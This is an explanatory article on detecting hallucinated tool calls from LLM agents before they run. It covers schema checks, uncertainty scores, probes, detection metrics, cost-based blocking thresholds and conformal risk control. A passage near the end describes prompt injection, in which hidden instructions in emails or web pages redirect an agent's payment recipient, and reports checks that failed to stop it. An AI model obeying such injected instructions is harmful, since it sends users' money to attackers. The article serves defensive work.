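# Detecting hallucinated tool calls before they run

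## Hallucinated tool calls and the checks that come before execution

A large language model only produces text, so developers connect it to tools, which are software that can look up an order, send an email or move money. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a request in an agreed format that contains a function name and arguments. The software around the model then carries out the request. An agent is a model that uses tools and chooses its own next steps.

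Models sometimes write tool calls that are well formed but wrong. The call may name a tool that does not exist or does not suit the request, or it may include an argument that nobody supplied. Researchers call this a hallucinated tool call, by analogy with the fluent but false statements that models produce in text. A reader can doubt a false statement, but a hallucinated call may have effects that nobody can undo. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) gives money transfers and deleted data as examples.

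A detector is any method that gives a tool call a risk score or a verdict in the short interval after the model finishes the call and before the software runs it. How useful it is depends on how many bad calls it catches, how many good calls it stops, and what happens to the calls it flags.

### From request to execution

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the cycle into five steps. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies its arguments and their types. OpenAI's service inserts these tool definitions into the system message, the instructions at the start of the prompt, so the model receives them as text. The model then replies with a call. The application parses the call, finds the matching code and runs it. It sends the result back to the model, which either answers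 the user or makes another call.

Hallucinated tool calls can be detected before they run because the model doesn't execute them itself. Between parsing and execution, the application holds a complete call that has not yet had any effect. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library of agent safeguards from IBM's developers, calls this the "pre-tool" stage. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) lists four responses to a flagged call: block it, ask the user to confirm it, fall back on another tool, or prompt the model again for a repaired call.

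For example, a shop's customer-service agent might have a tool called `issue_refund`. Its schema requires an `order_id`, a string of five digits, and allows an optional `reason` from a fixed list. A user asks for a refund for the order she placed on Monday. She gives no order number, and the agent has not looked up her orders. The model emits `issue_refund(order_id="73184", reason="customer_request")`, although 73184 appears nowhere in the conversation. The model should first have looked up Monday's order or asked her for the order number.

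Schema validation, the deterministic check that most careful engineers would put here, lets this call through. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, sets out the check as a short algorithm:

1. Reject the call if its tool is not in the registry, the list of tools that exist.
2. Reject it if it contains an argument that the tool's schema does not declare.
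3. Reject it if a required argument is missing.
4. Reject it if any value has the wrong type, lies outside the permitted range or is not on the permitted list.

`issue_refund` exists, both arguments are declared, the required one is present, and "73184" is a string of five digits, so the call passes validation. A stricter schema would not help much, because the same call would be correct in a conversation where the user had typed 73184. The validator receives the same input in both cases, so it must return the same result.

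The shop could check the number against its database. This would catch 73184 if it belongs to no order, but the refund tool would probably have returned an error in that case anyway. The harmful case is a number that belongs to a real order. Requiring the order to belong to this customer would block refunds on other people's orders, but it would still allow a refund for the order she placed on Wednesday and wants to keep. For some applications, OpenAI suggests a better remedy. If the code already knows the order, the refund tool can omit the `order_id` parameter and the code can supply the number, so the model has no chance to invent it. This works only when something other than the model has already determined which order the user means.

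### Which errors a schema can catch

There are many classifications of tool-call errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, describes one with seven types and another with four, while *ToolCritic* (2025) uses eight. For detection, it is most useful to sort errors by what it takes to notice them.

| Error | In the refund example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | A bracket is missing | The parser |
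| Missing tool | `refund_customer`, which does not exist | Schema validation with a registry check, or constrained decoding |
| Missing or undeclared field | No `order_id` | Schema validation or constrained decoding |
| Wrong type | A list where the schema requires a string | Schema validation or constrained decoding |
| Unsuitable tool | `cancel_order`, for an order that has arrived | A judgement of meaning |
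| Invented or misread value | 73184, or the number of Wednesday's order | A judgement of meaning |
| Unwarranted call | The user only asked how refunds work | A judgement of meaning |
| Skipped tool | The model tells her the refund is on its way and calls nothing | Nothing at this stage: there is no call |

The registry check matters even when a validator compares arguments with schemas. Iyer tested a schema validator that skipped the registry check, and it passed every invented tool because an invented tool has no schema to violate.

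Constrained decoding prevents formatting errors instead of catching them. A model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each from its vocabulary according to the probabilities it assigns. With constrained decoding, the software rules out any token that would break the schema before each draw. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. The constraint ensures that the model passes the number 2 rather than "two" or "2" as text. Anthropic promises that the tool name will be valid and the arguments will match the schema. Its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public beta in November 2025, and the feature became generally available in February 2026.

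The schema constraint is not always on. In OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, calls follow the schema on a "best effort" basis unless the developer asks for strict mode. The newer Responses interface enforces the schema by default when it can and otherwise falls back to best effort. Many agents use no such interface and instead describe the tools in the prompt, then parse whatever JSON (a text format for structured data) the model returns.

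Iyer compared the two arrangements on ten models, using 60 prompts per model designed to provoke bad calls. The models named nonexistent tools 34 times when they wrote free JSON and 3 times when they used an interface that received the schemas. The two weakest models made all three of those errors. The results come from a single independent researcher, and the prompts were adversarial, so the counts don't measure how often ordinary users would see such calls.

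Neither method ensures that the values in a call are correct. Constrained decoding may even lead the model to invent a value in the refund case, because once the model has begun the call, it must fill the required `order_id` field with five digits. OpenAI's guide shows how to allow null as a field's value, which at least lets the model omit the number.

Some hallucinated tool calls pass schema validation. Iyer scripted 400 calls in which one tool received the arguments of another, and 61 of them (15%) satisfied the schema of the tool they named. With a second set of tools, whose field names overlapped less, the share fell to 1.5%. The share therefore depends heavily on the tools, and these tests covered only this kind of error.

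*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) gives a more natural count, sorting the errors that 18 openly available models made on a public benchmark. The most accurate model, watt-tool-70B, got 8.8% of its calls wrong. Wrong values made up 4.1 percentage points of that and unnecessary calls 0.3, so about half its errors were ones no schema can catch. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), a study of agents that take spoken requests, wrong values accounted for 57.2% of failures for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and 54.3% for GPT-Realtime-1.5, though some of those values were misheard.

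Models still make errors of form, but some make far more than others. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) tested agents on long puzzles solved with tools. At the second of four difficulty levels, GPT-5 left out a required parameter 8.7 times per puzzle on average, GPT-5.4 did so 0.7 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did. A validator catches all of these errors with little computation, but other hallucinated calls are harder to catch.

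Unsuitable tool choices range from near misses to complete misunderstandings of the request. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) gives the examples of calling `send_sms` when the user asked for an email and `create_user` when the user asked to delete an account. *ToolCritic* describes how a premature call, made before the agent has what it needs, can lead to missing arguments. The refund call is premature in this way, and the invented number takes the place of the missing argument.

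Every method discussed here is limited by the failure in the last row of the table, which Healy and colleagues call "tool bypass". The model writes an answer as though it had used the tool, so a detector that scores calls has nothing to score. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), leaving out a needed tool was the most frequent mistake that models made in choosing tools, accounting for 62% of such mistakes for OpenAI's o1-mini and 89% for the smaller ToolACE-8B.

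### Where a risk score can come from

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens while writing the call. The sequence likelihood score adds up their negative logarithms, −Σ ln *p*, so a call made up of near-certain tokens scores close to zero, and less probable tokens raise the score. Suppose every token in the refund call had probability 1 except the three in the order number, which had probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. The score is −ln(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Other versions take the average over the tokens or use only the least probable one. Some uncertainty has nothing to do with error, since the probability may be split between two kinds of quotation mark, so Ye and colleagues also tried counting only the tokens that carry meaning. The method needs one generation and access to token probabilities, so the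 developer must either run the model or use a service that returns them.

Repeated sampling tests consistency instead of using those probabilities. The developer sends the model the same request several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks how much the calls differ. Semantic entropy first groups calls that mean the same thing (for instance, the same arguments in a different order) and then computes −Σ *q* ln *q*, where *q* is the share of samples in each group. If ten samples of the refund call contain one order number six times, a second three times and a third once, the entropy is about 0.90. Ten identical calls give zero, even if the order number in them is invented. The simplest form of the method requires only repeated queries, so it works with closed models, but ten samples require roughly ten times as much generation.

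A probe estimates whether a call is wrong from the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every token. These may carry information about an error that doesn't show in the output. Yeats and colleagues take the activations **z** at the last token of the call and fit a logistic regression, σ(**w**·**z** + *b*), which turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability of error. Healy and colleagues train a small neural network on activations from the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket. Both methods require access to the model's weights, or at least its activations, and a set of calls already labelled right or wrong. Customers of closed commercial models normally have neither weights nor activations. A probe adds little computation at run time because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

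The remaining source is a checker, a second model or a second prompt to the same one, that judges the proposed call. SPARC, a pre-tool component described by Wright and colleagues, takes the message history, the tool descriptions and the call as input. It applies fixed rules to catch errors of form, then uses one or more language models to judge whether the tool is appropriate and whether the values have any basis in the conversation. For the refund call, a good checker would flag that 73184 has no source, and it could explain the problem in words that the agent can use for a second attempt. A checker doesn't need access to the first model's internals, but it adds another model call before every action and can also be wrong.

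### Measuring a detector

As an invented example, suppose a detector assigns a probability of error to each of 100 proposed calls, ten of which are wrong.

| Stated probability of error | Calls | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 2% | 66 | 1 | 65 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The base rate, the share of all proposed calls that are wrong, is 10%. The developer sets a threshold to turn scores into flags. If the detector flags only the calls in the top row, it catches seven of the ten wrong ones, so its recall is 70%. Seven of its 14 flags are right, so its precision is 50%. The other seven are false alarms, which stop 8% of the correct calls. Setting the threshold at 10% instead raises recall to 90%, but it lowers precision to 26% and stops 28% of the correct calls. The better setting depends on how much harm a wrong refund does compared with a needless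 interruption.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never flags anything would classify 90 of the 100 calls correctly, the same number as this detector with the higher threshold.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which often differs between a benchmark and a live system. If only 2% of calls are wrong, a detector at the higher threshold, with 70% recall and 8% false alarms, catches 14 of the 20 bad calls in every 1,000 and stops about 76 good ones. Precision falls from 50% to about 16%, even though the detector has not changed.

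AUROC does not depend on a threshold or on the base rate. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, and the wrong call scores higher in 786 of them, counting ties as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Yeats and colleagues favour AUROC for comparing models that err at different rates, because it compares one wrong call with one correct call at a time. But a developer cannot tell from an AUROC how many correct calls the system will stop, so Yeats and colleagues also report the false-alarm rate at 90% recall, which for this table is the 28% given above.

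Calibration is separate from ranking. A detector is well calibrated if, among the calls to which it assigns a 10% probability of error, about 10% are wrong. The detector in the table meets this standard, with 50%, 10% and 1.5% wrong calls in its rows. If it had stated 90%, 60% and 30% for the same three groups, its ranking and AUROC would be unchanged, but its probabilities would be far too high. Conversely, a detector that gave every call a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated on these calls but useless for choosing which ones to stop. Ye and colleagues make the same point with a model that is right half the time.

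### Who decides that a call was wrong

All of these measures require knowing which calls were wrong, which researchers usually determine by comparing each call with a reference call. Ye and colleagues and Yeats and colleagues both use the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public collection of requests with tool definitions and reference answers. Its checker parses the model's call into a function name and arguments, so that spacing and argument order make no difference, and compares the result with the reference. Healy and colleagues remove the tool calls from recorded conversations and have the model produce its own. They label the new call hallucinated if the function name differs from the recorded one or the arguments don't match after normalisation.

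This is quick and repeatable, and it treats any disagreement with the reference as an error, which is often fair but can penalize harmless differences. If the reference for a refund request gives "other" as the reason and the model writes "customer_request", the call is labeled wrong even though the right customer gets the right amount back. Ye and colleagues report a similar real case, in which a model looking up Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* added the argument `year=1882`. The call counts as an error because the reference lacks that argument, even though 1882 is a date commonly given for the work. The label does not depend on whether the extra argument would have changed what the tool returned.

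When a valid alternative call is mislabelled as an error, a detector that rightly lets it pass appears to have missed one. A probe trained on these labels also learns in part to recognise departures from one dataset's conventions. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that any faults in the dataset carry over to their labels, and that it is hard to tell by comparing strings whether two calls are equivalent.

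Studies also differ in which failures they count. Ye and colleagues exclude unreadable outputs, which average 3.4% of the total, reasoning that a call that never executes can do no harm. Yeats and colleagues count them as errors. For Phi-4, one of their models, unreadable outputs make up about half of the errors the probe has to find.

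## Theory: when a risk score justifies stopping a call

To act on a risk score, an application needs a rule for when to stop a call. The simplest rule uses three numbers: the probability *p* that the call is wrong, the loss *L* if a wrong call runs, and the loss *B* if the application blocks a correct one. Running a correct call and blocking a wrong one both count as zero loss.

### The cost threshold

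If the call runs, the expected loss is *p*·*L*. If the application blocks it, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)·*B*. Blocking is cheaper when *p*·*L* > (1 − *p*)·*B*, which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose an agent is about to make an irreversible payment. A wrong payment loses 500 dollars, and blocking a correct one costs 5 dollars in delay and staff time. The threshold for blocking is a 5/505, or about 1%, chance of error, so the application should block the payment even if it is 98% likely to be right. If the agent is instead about to look up a product description, a wrong call wastes 10 cents' worth of time, but blocking a correct one still costs 5 dollars because the task stalls. The threshold is then 5/5.1, or about 98%, and nearly every lookup should run. The two tools therefore need different thresholds, and a call with a 10% chance of being wrong should go ahead if it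 is a lookup but stop if it is a payment.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*, and a rough estimate of that ratio is often enough. If a wrong payment costs 250 dollars instead of 500, the threshold moves from 1% to 2%.

The idea comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, let the machine reject a character instead of guessing, and derived the rule that minimises expected loss for given penalties. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in a form that suits tools, because it lets the penalty for rejection vary from case to case. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c*(*x*) for rejecting case *x*, the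 system should reject whenever its probability of error is at least *c*(*x*).

For an error that costs *L*, Chow's threshold becomes *c*/*L*. This differs slightly from *B*/(*B* + *L*) because Chow's rule assigns a cost to every rejection, including the rejection of a wrong answer. Which threshold is better depends on what happens after a block. If the refund agent must then ask the customer for her order number, the question takes the same time whether 73184 was right or wrong, so *c*/*L* applies. With *c* at 5 dollars, the threshold for the payment is still 1%. For the lookup, *c*/*L* is 50, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so the application should never block the lookup.

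Machine-learning researchers call this setting selective prediction, or learning with a reject option. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe its two competing goals as accuracy on the cases the system answers and coverage, the share of cases it answers. Ye and colleagues measured this trade-off for tool calls. On requests that needed several calls and offered a choice of functions, refusing the most uncertain 30% of calls raised accuracy on the rest from 79% to 86%.

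In these figures, 21 of every 100 calls were wrong. The 70 that still ran included about 10 wrong calls, so the 30 refused included about 11 wrong and 19 correct. Refusing those 30 is better than running everything if 11·*L* exceeds 19·*B*, so a wrong call must do at least 1.7 times as much harm as a needless stop. On the simplest requests, where accuracy rose from just under 92% to 96%, the refused calls included about 5 wrong and 25 correct, so a wrong call must do nearly 5 times as much harm.

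*L* can vary between calls to the same tool. A refund may be for 8 dollars or 800, and some mistakes do no lasting harm because the agent notices them and tries again. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, argues that the key question for control is whether a wrong step now would change the outcome, not how likely the run is to fail. If a wrong step would not change the outcome, *L* is small even when *p* is close to 1.

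### What a flag is worth at a given base rate

If 5% of 1,000 proposed calls are wrong, a detector with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 30 of the 50 wrong calls and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Precision is 30/125, or 24%, so about three flags in four are false alarms.

That precision may still be good enough. Precision is the average *p* among flagged calls, so the developer can compare it with *B*/(*B* + *L*). Blocking the flagged calls costs 475 dollars. It prevents 15,000 dollars of losses if all 1,000 calls are payments, but only 3 dollars if they are all lookups.

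For payments, the detector leaves 875 calls unflagged, and 20 of those are wrong. That is 2.3%, which is still above the 1% threshold. Running all 1,000 payments loses $25,000. Blocking only the flagged ones reduces the loss to $10,475, and blocking every payment reduces it to $4,750. With this detector and this base rate, the agent should not make payments on its own.

A flag multiplies the odds that a call is wrong by recall divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.6/0.1 = 6. The absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. At a 5% base rate, the odds start at 1 to 19, so a flag raises them to 6 to 19 (24%) and its absence lowers them to 0.44 to 19 (2.3%). The decision about a payment changes at odds of 1 to 100.

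This detector therefore affects the decision about a payment only if the base rate is between about 0.17% and 2.2%. At lower rates every payment should run, even if it is flagged, and at higher rates every payment should stop. The most accurate model in the benchmark test by Yeats and colleagues had a base rate of 8.8%, far above this range. So for an expensive action, a detector of this quality is useful only with a model that already makes few mistakes.

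### False alarms over a whole task

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of calls in a task. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, all correct, and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, about 88% of runs would have at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Reducing that share to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per call.

Missed errors accumulate in the same way. If 5% of calls are wrong and the detector has 60% recall, 2% of all calls are wrong and run anyway. Over 20 independent calls, 33% of runs would include at least one such call.

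The independence assumption is doubtful because many causes of a false alarm last for the whole run. The conversation may be unusually long, or the customer's order number may have an odd format that raises the score every time it appears. If half of all runs have a false-alarm rate of 2% per call and the other half 18%, the average is still 10%, but the share of runs with a false alarm falls from 88% to 66%. If the detector flags every call in one run out of ten and nothing in the others, the share is only 10%. The average is two false alarms per run in all these cases, but dependence concentrates them in fewer runs.

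Wrong calls also cluster, because an agent builds each step on its own earlier output. An order number invented at step 3, for example, can be reused at step 4. Lin and colleagues examined recorded runs of up to 50 steps from four models and found that errors at different steps were correlated. They also show that good calibration at each step does not imply good calibration for the whole run. Suppose each step of a two-step task is right 90% of the time and the detector correctly estimates this. Multiplying the two estimates gives the run an 81% chance of success, but the true chance is 90% if the two errors always occur together and 80% if they never do.

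The experiments also suggest that a call's position in the run matters. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and pooling all steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. A threshold fitted to pooled calls could therefore be too lenient near the end of a task, when an agent may well make the payment or refund that the earlier steps prepared for.

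### When to repair a call and when to ask a person

Blocking a correct call leaves the user's request unmet. The application can instead prompt the model to write the call again and run the new version. Suppose this repair fixes a wrong call with probability *s*, breaks a correct one with probability *b*, and costs *r* in time and computation. If a broken call does the same damage as any other wrong call, the expected loss is *r* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*bL*. Repair is cheaper than running the original when

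*p*·*s*·*L* > *r* + (1 − *p*)·*b*·*L*.

The left side is the loss that repair prevents, and the right side is the loss from the attempt itself plus the loss from damaging correct calls.

Solving for *p* gives a threshold of (*b* + *r*/*L*)/(*s* + *b*). As *L* grows, *r*/*L* shrinks towards zero and the threshold falls towards *b*/(*s* + *b*). With *s* = 60% and *b* = 2%, the threshold never falls below 3.2%, so such a repair makes a payment with a 1% chance of being wrong more dangerous, however large the payment is. If *b* rises to 10%, the minimum rises to 14%.

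Human review also adds a loss of *h* per call, and the reviewer misses a share *m* of the wrong calls. If the reviewer approves every correct call, the expected loss is *h* + *p*·*m*·*L*. Review has a lower expected loss than running the call when *p* > *h*/((1 − *m*)*L*), and a lower expected loss than blocking it when *p* < (*B* − *h*)/(*B* + *mL*). A reviewer who rejects a share *f* of the correct calls adds (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B* to the expected loss.

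The table gives the range of *p* in which each response is cheapest, using invented values: *B* = 5 dollars, *s* = 60%, *b* = 2%, *r* = 10 cents, *h* = 2 dollars and *m* = 10%.

| Loss from a wrong call | Run | Repair | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | below 98% | never | never | above 98% |
| 5 dollars | below 6.5% | 6.5% to 70% | never | above 70% |
| 50 dollars | below 3.5% | 3.5% to 6.4% | 6.4% to 30% | above 30% |
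| 500 dollars | below 0.4% | never | 0.4% to 5.5% | above 5.5% |

Repair suits calls whose errors have a modest cost. When an error costs 500 dollars, repair is no longer worthwhile, because a 2% chance of spoiling a correct payment alone costs 10 dollars on average, twice as much as blocking the payment. Review suits calls that are probably right but would be expensive if wrong.

In the earlier example of 1,000 payments, the application should block the flagged payments, which each have a 24% chance of being wrong, and send the unflagged ones, at 2.3%, to the reviewer. The total loss is then 3,225 dollars, compared with 4,500 if there is no detector and the reviewer checks every payment. Sending the flagged payments to the reviewer and running the rest would lose 11,750 dollars, mostly because the 20 wrong payments without a flag would run.

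These figures depend heavily on the reviewer's miss rate. If the reviewer misses half of the wrong calls instead of a tenth, reviewing a 500-dollar payment is the cheapest response only when *p* is between 0.8% and 1.2%. The values of *m*, *s* and *b* have to come from measurements of real reviewers and repairs.

### From a ranking to a threshold

None of these calculations uses AUROC, because choosing a threshold requires more than a ranking. For example, two different detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.75. Detector A gives half of the wrong calls a high score and every other call the same low score. Detector B gives half of the correct calls a low score and every other call the same high score. With either detector, a random wrong call outranks a random correct one half the time and ties with it otherwise.

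If 50 of 1,000 payments are wrong, detector A catches 25 of them with no false alarms. The other 25 run and lose 12,500 dollars, which is worse than blocking every payment. Detector B stops all 50 wrong payments but also blocks 475 correct ones, for a loss of 2,375 dollars. For lookups, detector A is better because it blocks 25 useless lookups and no good ones, while detector B would block 475 good ones.

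The scores may also be poor estimates of the probability of error. The tokens of the invented refund call had a joint probability of 0.18, which, taken literally, would imply an 82% chance of error. Ye and colleagues found that joint probability understates the chance that a tool call is correct. A developer who applied the 1% threshold to it directly would block every payment whose tokens had a joint probability below 0.99. The average token probability overstates the chance that a call is correct. It was 0.97 in their tests, although fewer than 90% of the calls were correct. Recalibration can correct these errors, and Ye and colleagues point out that it changes where the threshold should lie but not which score is preferable.

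A detector does not need to be calibrated everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a probability is on. For the payment, error probabilities of 40% and 80% are both above the threshold and lead to the same decision, but 0.5% and 2% are on opposite sides, so the detector must distinguish them.

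Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is no longer appropriate when the probabilities are themselves estimates from data. They prefer a method that sets the threshold from the costs and the detector's measured recall and false-alarm rates. For a tool-using agent, this means collecting labelled calls from the system in question and computing the average loss at each candidate threshold:

base rate × (1 − recall) × *L* + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × *B*.

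The developer then picks the threshold with the smallest loss. At a 5% base rate, one more percentage point of recall on payments is worth an increase of about five points in the false-alarm rate. For lookups, a one-point increase in the false-alarm rate would have to add 950 points of recall to break even, so almost no flag is worth acting on.

Errors in the estimates may also differ from tool to tool. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study that classified remote-sensing images, found that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, a separate threshold for each class gives a better trade-off than Chow's single threshold. Agents already need separate thresholds because mistakes have different consequences for different tools, but each threshold requires its own labelled data, which can mean a lot of labelling. If a developer checks 300 calls with similar scores and finds no errors, they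 can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, which is barely enough for the payment example.

The labels must also match the loss. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that the choice of correctness test can strongly affect the conclusions of an experiment on confidence. If the labels count a harmless extra argument as an error, a detector calibrated to them overstates the chance of losing *L*, and the application blocks too many calls.

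### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal methods use labelled data to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee, and they do not require a calibrated score. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, apply one of them, conformal risk control, to the arguments of tool calls. For whole calls, the procedure starts with *n* labelled examples and a budget α, the highest acceptable chance that a call is wrong and runs anyway. For each threshold τ, the developer counts the wrong calls that would run, *k*(τ), and then picks the most permissive threshold for which

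(*k*(τ) + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 labelled calls and a budget of 1%, at most nine wrong calls may pass. If 50 of the 999 are wrong, the threshold has to catch at least 41 of them. With fewer than 99 labelled calls, no threshold can meet a 1% budget, because 1/(*n* + 1) exceeds 1% even when *k* is zero.

The guarantee puts no limit on false alarms, so a poor detector can satisfy it by stopping almost everything. In one test by Rahman and colleagues, the score carried almost no information about which arguments were bad. The method stayed within its budget but blocked or changed 84% of the harmless arguments. The procedure also doesn't weigh *L* against *B*, so the developer has to consider both when choosing α.

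The guarantee is also an average, which can hide failures in the arguments that matter most. Rahman and colleagues study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to change, for example, the account that receives a payment. This differs from a model inventing an account number, but in both cases the software must decide whether to let a value through. Arguments that name a recipient or account made up about 12% of all arguments in their data, so a 1% limit on errors across all arguments could allow errors in about 8% of these if they all fell there. On one benchmark, a method with a 10% limit had an overall error rate of only 2.9% but let through every recipient or account that an attacker had changed.

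The proposed remedy is a separate budget and threshold for each kind of argument. In a test that replayed recorded runs of six models under attack, without letting the agents react to a block, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.7% to zero. Task success also fell, from 35.1% to 9.9%, when the software rejected flagged calls, but restoring a trusted value in place of the flagged one kept it at 25.2%. A simpler rule with a fixed threshold and no guarantee let 2.1% of attacks succeed and kept task success at 27.2% even when it rejected calls. Each calibration set held at most 22 examples of passwords and other credentials, too few for a useful guarantee specific to them. The smallest budget the method could certify for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

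The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the labelled calls and the new call were equally likely to come in any order. Calls drawn independently from one stable source meet this condition, but an agent's successive calls generally do not, because each depends on earlier ones and a blocked call changes what the agent tries next. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that users adapt to earlier responses, retrieval sources change, and model updates can shift the distribution of outputs. It points to newer conformal methods for data that drift or arrive in sequence.

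When new calls come from a different distribution than the calibration data, the limit on the error rate rises from α to α plus the distance between the two distributions, and the developer seldom knows that distance. Labelling new data and resetting the threshold restores the guarantee. Rahman and colleagues also froze their thresholds and applied them to tool sets absent from the calibration data. The error rate stayed within a 2% limit in all 24 conditions, which is encouraging, though the theory does not guarantee it.

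Treating a whole run as the unit avoids the dependence between steps, provided that the runs themselves are exchangeable. The developer would count a run as a failure if any wrong call in it ran. This also better reflects what a user experiences, since a 1% limit on each call allows wrong calls to run in as many as 20% of 20-call tasks. Recorded runs do not show what the agent would have done after a block, but this does not matter if a flag ends the run and hands the task to a person, because the run would match the recording up to the first flag. However, with a false-alarm rate of 10% per call, most 20-call tasks would be handed to a person.

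Several papers from 2026 apply conformal methods to larger units than a single argument. Rahman and colleagues cite CORA, which controls the risk of whole actions by agents that operate phone interfaces. *G-CARB* (2026) proposes a conformal risk budget for harm from combinations of actions, and *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) addresses the risk of complete runs. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) also analyzes complete runs, but after they fail. It identifies a block of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability, so that software can restore the agent to an earlier state. Restoring the agent cannot undo an irreversible payment, so such a payment has to be checked before execution.

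## Benchmark tests of token probabilities and repeated sampling

The rules in the previous section assume that a risk score is available. The easiest scores to obtain come from the model that writes the call. A developer can read the probabilities of the call's tokens, send the model the same request several times and compare the calls, or ask the model whether its call is right. These methods don't need a second model or a trained classifier, but choosing a threshold still requires labelled calls.

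### Scores from one call

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability the model assigned to token *i* of a call, given the request and the tokens before it. The uncertainty of that token is −ln *p*ᵢ. The sequence likelihood score and the two variants mentioned earlier combine these values over a call of *n* tokens:

- highest token uncertainty: max(−ln *p*ᵢ)
- average token uncertainty: −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ
- sequence likelihood score: −Σ ln *p*ᵢ

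Suppose the refund call has 20 tokens, all certain except the three in its invented order number. A second call has 60 tokens, six with a probability of 0.7 and the rest certain.

| | Refund call | Longer call |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain tokens | 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 | six at 0.7 |
| Highest token uncertainty | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Average token uncertainty | 0.086 | 0.036 |
| Sequence likelihood score | 1.71 | 2.14 |

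The first two scores rank the refund call as riskier, but the sum ranks the longer call as riskier. A good argument for the sum is that a call is wrong if any part of it is wrong. The six mild doubts in the longer call combine to give it a joint probability of 12%, compared with 18% for the refund call. But the sum never falls as a call gets longer, so a long correct call can score higher than a short wrong one.

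Some studies replace the token uncertainty, −ln *p*ᵢ, with the entropy at each position, −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over all the tokens the model could have written there. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so it doesn't depend on which token the model writes. If the model assigns 90% probability to one digit and 10% to another, the entropy is 0.33 whichever it writes, while the token uncertainty is 0.11 for the likely digit and 2.3 for the unlikely one.

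Developers have also proposed using entropy and its variance to detect hallucinated function calls. An article that does this, listed on the bookmark site klotz.me and tagged with the name Salman Paracha, argues that errors in structured output appear as statistical anomalies in the model's token confidence. Research on question answering gives this some support. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in average entropy between hallucinated and faithful answers and found that the shape of the distribution still helped distinguish them. Their score combines an answer's average entropy with its highest value. The error rates they prove for it shrink as outputs get longer, so these guarantees are weaker for a 20-token call than for a paragraph.

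### Scores from repeated calls

To calculate semantic entropy, the developer can parse the sampled calls and group those with the same function name and arguments. Suppose seven of ten refund calls contain order number 73184 and three contain 73148. The entropy of this split is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms).

Parsing matters because the same call can be written in several ways. If four of the seven calls put `order_id` first and three put `reason` first, comparing them as text gives a 4–3–3 split and an entropy of 1.09. That is higher than the entropy of the parsed calls, even though the order of the arguments doesn't change what the tool does.

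For ordinary prose, semantic entropy usually uses a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another. Ye and colleagues tried this on function calls from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and got an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 when they grouped calls only if their text was identical. They attribute the difference to the structure of calls, which are equivalent when they pass the same values to the same function, so implication is the wrong test.

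### Asking the model about its own call

The developer can also ask the model directly whether a proposed call is correct. In one version, called P(true), the prompt contains the request, the tool definitions, the proposed call and two possible answers, A for true and B for false. The score is the probability the model assigns to A. Ye and colleagues also included the ten sampled calls in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", so their version needs more computation than sampling alone. Their prompt began with two worked examples of dividing 19 by 53, one with the numerator and denominator in the right places and the other with them swapped.

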